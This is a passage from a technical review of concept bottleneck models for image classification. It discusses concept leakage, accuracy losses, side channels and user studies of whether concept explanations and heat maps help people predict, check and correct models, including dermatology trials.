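De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that much of VLG-CBM's accuracy comes from leakage, even with few concepts. To label its training images, VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in the classes that a language model linked to it. A concept marked in just one class is almost another name for that class. The researchers replaced VLG-CBM's concepts for CUB with phrases such as "bird pizza", and with only one or two concepts per decision, the model still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy. When they instead looked for the real concepts in every image, the model identified 69.1% of the birds using about five concepts per decision, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network.

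M-CBM takes its concepts from the backbone, using a sparse autoencoder to split the backbone's features into candidate concepts. GPT-4.1, a model that handles both images and text, names each concept by comparing images that activate it with images that do not. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images of various classes, and M-CBM uses these labels to train a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a sparse linear label predictor.

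De Santis and colleagues also replace NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). They object that an NEC of 5 allows a model with three classes at most 15 concepts, which may be too few if the images in a class vary a lot. A pineapple can appear peeled or growing in a field, and each picture needs different concepts. NCC is the number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs, averaged over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the four largest cover 9.6 of the total of 10, so the count is 4.

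The table gives their results on ImageNet. Discover-then-Name is the method that names the entries of a dictionary learned from CLIP.

| Model | Backbone | Concepts | Accuracy at NCC 5 | Average over limits of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | ResNet-50 | – | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | ResNet-50 | 2,648 | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-50 | 4,523 | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP ResNet-50 | 8,192 | 46.7% | 57.2% |
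| Discover-then-Name | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4,096 | 60.2% | 70.0% |

(The first row has no limit on concepts and applies only to the two models that share its backbone.)

With about five concepts per decision, M-CBM is 4 points less accurate than its backbone and makes about a sixth more errors. Under the stricter NEC limit of 5, it scores 71.2%. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy falls further, from 79.4% to 72.8%.

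Relying only on what the concept names express probably reduces accuracy more than these figures suggest. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with random words still do much better than chance at low limits. On CUB, M-CBM was more accurate than its random-word version with three to five concepts per decision, but about equally accurate with ten or more. The averages over limits up to 30 may therefore include a good deal of leakage.

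ResNet-50 is also an old backbone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* compares backbones on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, without fixing the number of concepts per decision. With ResNet-50, the best concept model scored 90.1%, against 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. With Perception Encoder, a newer and stronger backbone, the concept model scored 96.1% and the linear classifier 96.6%. The gap shrank from 1.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the bottleneck increased errors by about 14% with both backbones. On all of ImageNet, the concept model with Perception Encoder reached 81.6%.

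The same paper found a much larger loss on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, where accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 47.3% to 35.4%. Accuracy also depended on which vision-language model supplied the concept labels. On ImageNet100 with ResNet-50, it was 90.1% with labels from SigLIP and 85.6% with labels from SAIL.

Other recent results are harder to interpret. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 77% to 80% on ImageNet, using several backbones and 3,545 of VLG-CBM's concepts. It gives all images of a class the same concept labels by majority vote, so the concept scores can be accurate just because the network recognises the class.

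*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares concept models with a linear classifier on eight smaller datasets, three of which are in the table. PS-CBM was the most accurate of the four recent methods on most of the datasets.

| Dataset | Linear classifier | PS-CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 84.4% | 82.0% | 76.1% |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 78.8% | 80.4% | 19.8% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 39.1% | 42.4% | 33.6% |

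PS-CBM was more accurate than the linear classifier on two of these datasets. This is consistent with the argument that a bottleneck cannot help the best possible predictor, because a linear classifier on a fixed backbone is not that predictor. The loss in accuracy can vary widely between methods, as Label-free CBM's 59-point loss on the artificial birds shows.

Premise 4 is therefore plausible for everyday photographs, where the best recent methods lose a few points of accuracy, but it does not hold for every method or dataset. For a medical task, a loss of 6 or 7 points could outweigh the benefit of a readable explanation unless doctors can recover the lost accuracy by correcting the concepts.

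### More concepts

The simplest way to regain accuracy is to add concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found that accuracy, averaged over CUB and two sets of small images, rose with the number of concepts and nearly levelled off at 300. Fifty concepts already gave reasonable results.

A longer list of concepts takes more time to check, and Stammer and colleagues add that large dictionaries tend to contain duplicates or to split one concept into several. Correcting one concept's score then has less effect, because its near-copies keep their old scores. A dense formula over a long list can also recover almost all the information in the backbone, regardless of the concepts' names. On six image datasets with 7 to 102 classes, their method, ANYBOTTLE, used a small selected set of concepts and stayed close to the accuracy of a black-box classifier on the same backbone.

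ANYBOTTLE can also vary the number of concepts by image. Each training step uses a new random cutoff and keeps only the concepts selected before it, so the label predictor learns to work with any number of them. For a new image, ANYBOTTLE adds concepts in the order they were selected until the model is confident enough. Harder images therefore get longer explanations.

### A richer label predictor

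A more complex label predictor, such as a small neural network or a set of logical rules, can also recover accuracy, though Knab and colleagues note that this makes the classifier harder to interpret. With a neural network, a reader sees which concepts the model detected but not how they led to the label, whereas short rules remain readable.

Another option is to keep the linear formula and train it better. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* uses distillation, which trains the label predictor to match both the correct labels and the outputs of a classifier without a bottleneck. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365.

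The explanation looks the same after distillation because it is still a weighted sum of the same concept scores. The concept predictor is trained before distillation, so distillation cannot add leakage to the scores, but it can adjust the weights to exploit leakage that is already there. The paper calls for further tests of this. The non-linear layer in its concept predictor offers some protection. With that layer, switching to irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, whereas a fully linear model was unaffected.

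### A path around the concepts

A residual path, or side channel, carries extra information from the image to the label predictor, bypassing the named concepts. It can make up for missing concepts and for a label predictor that is too simple. Debot and Marra point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) that, for the rule "exactly one of A and B", a side channel can supply "A and not B" and "B and not A" as two extra inputs, so a linear formula only has to add them.

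The explanation is incomplete whenever the side channel influences the label. In the extreme case, the side channel carries the label itself and the concepts are not used. Debot and Marra show that several designs fit this description, including the vectors in concept embedding models and the selector that chooses a rule in their earlier Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR).

They measure how much a model depends on its side channel with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). To compute it, they replace the side channel's content with something that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training data, and count how often the label stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 test labels do not change, the score is 60%. (The paper gives a margin of error of 2 points for this case, but its formula implies about 4.)

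Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on digit sums, where the concepts were complete and some label predictors were flexible enough to work without a side channel. A model is therefore likely to use a side channel that is available during training, whether or not the task requires it.

A penalty for differences between the model's predictions with and without the side channel is meant to discourage the model from relying on that channel. In one test, a model with a linear label predictor was trained on celebrity photographs to decide whether a person looks young. Without the penalty, it was right 84.9% of the time, and many of its largest weights were on unnamed inputs from the side channel. With the penalty, it was right 84.8% of the time, and the large weights were on concepts such as "gray hair". The penalty also made the models respond better to corrections.

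The penalty cannot make up for a label predictor that is too simple. On digit sums, the models with linear predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. CMR had the same problem at first, although its rules can express addition. After Debot and Marra changed how it learns those rules, it was almost perfectly accurate and hardly used the side channel.

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead limit the side channel by randomly switching it off during training. They report accuracy similar to that of black-box models, even when concepts are missing. In Debot and Marra's comparison on celebrity photographs, this approach reduced dependence on the side channel less than their own penalty did.

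A high SIS does not prove that the label depends only on what the concept names describe. SIS is calculated without testing whether the concepts match their names, so a model with no side channel scores 100% even if its "red crown" score contains a lot of leaked information about the species.

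## Whether people can use the explanations

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing them to people and measuring how well they can then predict the model's output, notice its mistakes, or correct it. Users predict the output by saying which label the model will give a new image. They notice mistakes by telling wrong labels from right ones without knowing the answer. They correct the model by overriding a wrong label or, in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), by changing a wrong concept score.

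People can like or trust an explanation without being able to use it. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly. If an explanation persuades people to follow the model every time, they get 80 right. To do better, they have to trust the model less when it is wrong, so that they reject some of the 20 wrong labels.

### Heat maps and wrong labels

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each to test Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The workers did not see the class names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

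In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the correct label, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for bird photographs:

| Explanation | Believed the model when it was right | Believed the model when it was wrong | Picked the correct label, model right | Picked the correct label, model wrong |
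|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Grad-CAM helped them identify the correct label only when the model had predicted it. When the model was wrong and people were asked which label it had predicted, they answered correctly 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave people some information about which label the model preferred, but almost none about whether that label was correct.

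BagNet shows that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be of limited use to people. A BagNet adds up the values in each class's heat map and chooses the class with the highest total, so its maps are part of the computation. People could predict its output by picking the strongest of four maps, but they succeeded only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the maps for the leading classes look alike.

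The participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 before the task, and at 3.5 after learning how they had scored.

The study compared people's performance with chance, not with that of a group without explanations. The workers also could not check a map against the bird, as a birdwatcher who knew the proposed species could. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE was unfair to prototype networks because it hid the similarity values they use and did not follow their actual classification process.

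### Heat maps and predicting the model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps teach people how a model behaves. Its 1,150 participants were also online workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some groups saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so the maps could not reveal the answers. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions and were made without using the model.

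Each of the three tests used a different pair of classes. The first model told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to distinguish. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of people who studied without maps, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

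| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heat maps helped people predict the model's labels for huskies and wolves. By the last test, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied without maps. The type of map accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores on this task and 4% on the leaves. None of the maps made a significant difference on the foxes.

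Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the highlighted regions of the two classes look alike, and they found that maps were less useful the more similar those regions were. If both foxes have ears, knowing that a model uses the ears doesn't tell the reader which property of them matters. This is the complaint in premise 6, that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. With the huskies, the location was enough, because a map that highlights snow around a dog reveals the rule. Three pairs of classes are too few to exclude other explanations, but the pattern fits the premise well.

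They also measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest and recording how far the class score fell. Maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people than the others, and some of the most useful maps did badly. This could be because removing pixels creates unnatural images, or because people cannot read the more faithful maps.

### How many concepts people can handle

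Concepts should make it easier to see which property mattered, but people have to be able to recognise them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 online workers photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked the concepts they could see, and a linear formula turned their marks into scores for four classes. They had to predict which class the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

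| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's label predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

(For the concept groups, the predicted label is the class with the highest score from the participant's marks.)

The researchers used only images for which the formula gave the model's label when applied to the true concepts. Anyone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so people lost about 35 points entirely through errors in recognising concepts. The formula is as readable as any in a CBM, but people who used it did only slightly better than people who looked at examples.

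When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. The usual concept bottleneck model (CBM) for the bird photographs in CUB has 112 concepts. Models that use about five concepts per decision stay well under 32, but someone who wants to find a concept the model has missed must still look through the rest of the list.

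Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that post-hoc concept explanations depend heavily on the images used to define the concepts. They explained one scene classifier twice, using two collections of photographs with labelled objects. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but plaything and road with the second. For a cornfield, the second collection gave tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. A reader could therefore form two quite different ideas of how the same classifier works.

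TCAV's concept directions had the same problem. For 32 concepts in both collections, the directions from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although each detected its concept well within its own collection. In a CBM, by contrast, changing the concept dataset changes the model itself, so the explanation can remain faithful, but the dataset still determines which reasons can appear in the explanation.

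### When people correct the concepts

Most evidence that corrections help a CBM comes from simulations of an expert who fixes every mistake they are told to fix and never changes a concept that was already right.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people correct the concepts a model had predicted. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. They worked with a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that used 22 concepts and diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. Participants could adjust each concept with a slider, which updated the model's diagnosis.

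Seven of the twelve used the sliders, making 93 changes. Their diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made no changes. The changes generally improved the accuracy of the list of concepts or left it unchanged, but mostly failed to improve the model's diagnoses. Participants typically changed only two or three concepts per photograph, which may be too few to improve a diagnosis, as in Koh's simulations with birds. About half the changes were also made to see how the model would react, not to fix an error.

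In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Seeing the concepts behind the advice improved their choice of moves. With the more accurate of two models, players who saw the concepts chose correctly 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the advice. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further, but each group had only 13 players, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

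Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test with 705 people. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. The table shows how often people were right.

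| What the model provided | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On the sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. But these groups did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the label on either task. Someone who followed the model every time would have scored 80%, so people with concepts gained at most three points by using their own judgement.

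The emails provide the best evidence that concepts help people notice mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts gave the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. The same comparison showed no significant difference on the sparrows.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. This may be because people who choose to use the controls are more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participant made no difference on the emails, so carefulness is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Their argument is reasonable, but care may matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails.

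People's corrections were also far less reliable than simulated ones. On the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. If one of the six concepts is wrong, they would fix an average of 0.33 mistakes and introduce 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 new ones, assuming they do not undo their changes. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, so the same calculation gives 0.22 fixed and 0.45 introduced. This may be why accuracy was higher when people changed concepts on the sparrows (88%, compared with 79% when they changed nothing) but not on the emails.

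The sparrow task was also easier than most real tasks because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the annotations by hand. On the full CUB dataset, where some features are hidden, people would have much more to check.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

In medicine, the users are experts who already have names for what they see. Yet the systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found that, of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, 17 used image-based explanations and only eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

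*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. The system looks for characteristics such as "grey patterns" and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two from a list of melanoma signs, which makes it a neuro-symbolic classifier with a single rule. It names and outlines each characteristic it finds. The dermatologists who advised on the design had objected to ordinary heat maps because the colours hid the lesion.

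In the study, 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases: without help, with the system's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its explanation.

| Measure | No help | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

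(Accuracy here is the average of the rates for melanomas and moles.)

Seeing the system's diagnosis alone improved the clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. It did not make them better at noticing mistakes, and they agreed with wrong diagnoses more often, though this increase was not significant.

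When a clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician trusted the system more if it named the same characteristics. Such agreement does not guarantee that the characteristics are right, because clinicians often disagreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), two clinicians' lists for the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, about as much as a clinician's list overlapped with the system's. Researchers who simulate corrections assume that an expert will supply the annotated value, but two dermatologists might correct the same score in opposite directions.

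A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or less than half an image per person, and the standardised effect size was small (0.29). Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the explanations worked better this time because the system showed only the one it was most confident in.

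Everyone saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then with the explanation, so part of the gain could come from looking at the same lesion twice. The researchers consider this unlikely, citing evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. A control group that saw only the diagnosis both times would have shown whether the second look helped. Some of the gain may also come from following the system more often. In the 753 cases in the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists disagreed with the system 109 times before they saw explanations and 95 times afterwards. The system was right on 86.5% of its test images, so deferring to it would usually have led to the right diagnosis.

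The newer system also no longer derives its diagnosis from the characteristics, which breaks premise 1. To improve accuracy, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics, both computed from the same features. The clinical study that found a significant gain in accuracy therefore used explanations that may not have been the system's reasons. The explanations may have helped by drawing attention to real signs of melanoma, which they could do without being faithful.

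Both studies used selected images on a screen, and in the second study half of the images were melanomas. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* tested an AI system in patient care but did not examine explanations or whether the system changed doctors' decisions.

### Comparing concepts with heat maps

Few studies compare the two kinds of explanation directly. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed 24 people heat maps, concepts and prototypes for bird photographs. The explanations were mock-ups, which made the presentation easier to control, but meant the study couldn't test whether people would catch a real model's mistakes.

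*Visual-TCAV* (2024) compares ordinary heat maps with a method that produces a separate map for each named concept. The test images contained an object and an added tag, and an AI model, GPT-5, answered in place of people when asked which of the two had mattered more to the classifier. It was right 98% of the time with the concept maps, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with Integrated Gradients. The question named the two concepts that the concept maps showed separately, which gave those maps an advantage.

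Furby's study with dermatologists came closer to a comparison with real users. Six participants saw both concepts and saliency maps, and 81.7% of their diagnoses were correct, compared with 75.0% for the six who saw only concepts. With groups this small, the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody used saliency maps without concepts.
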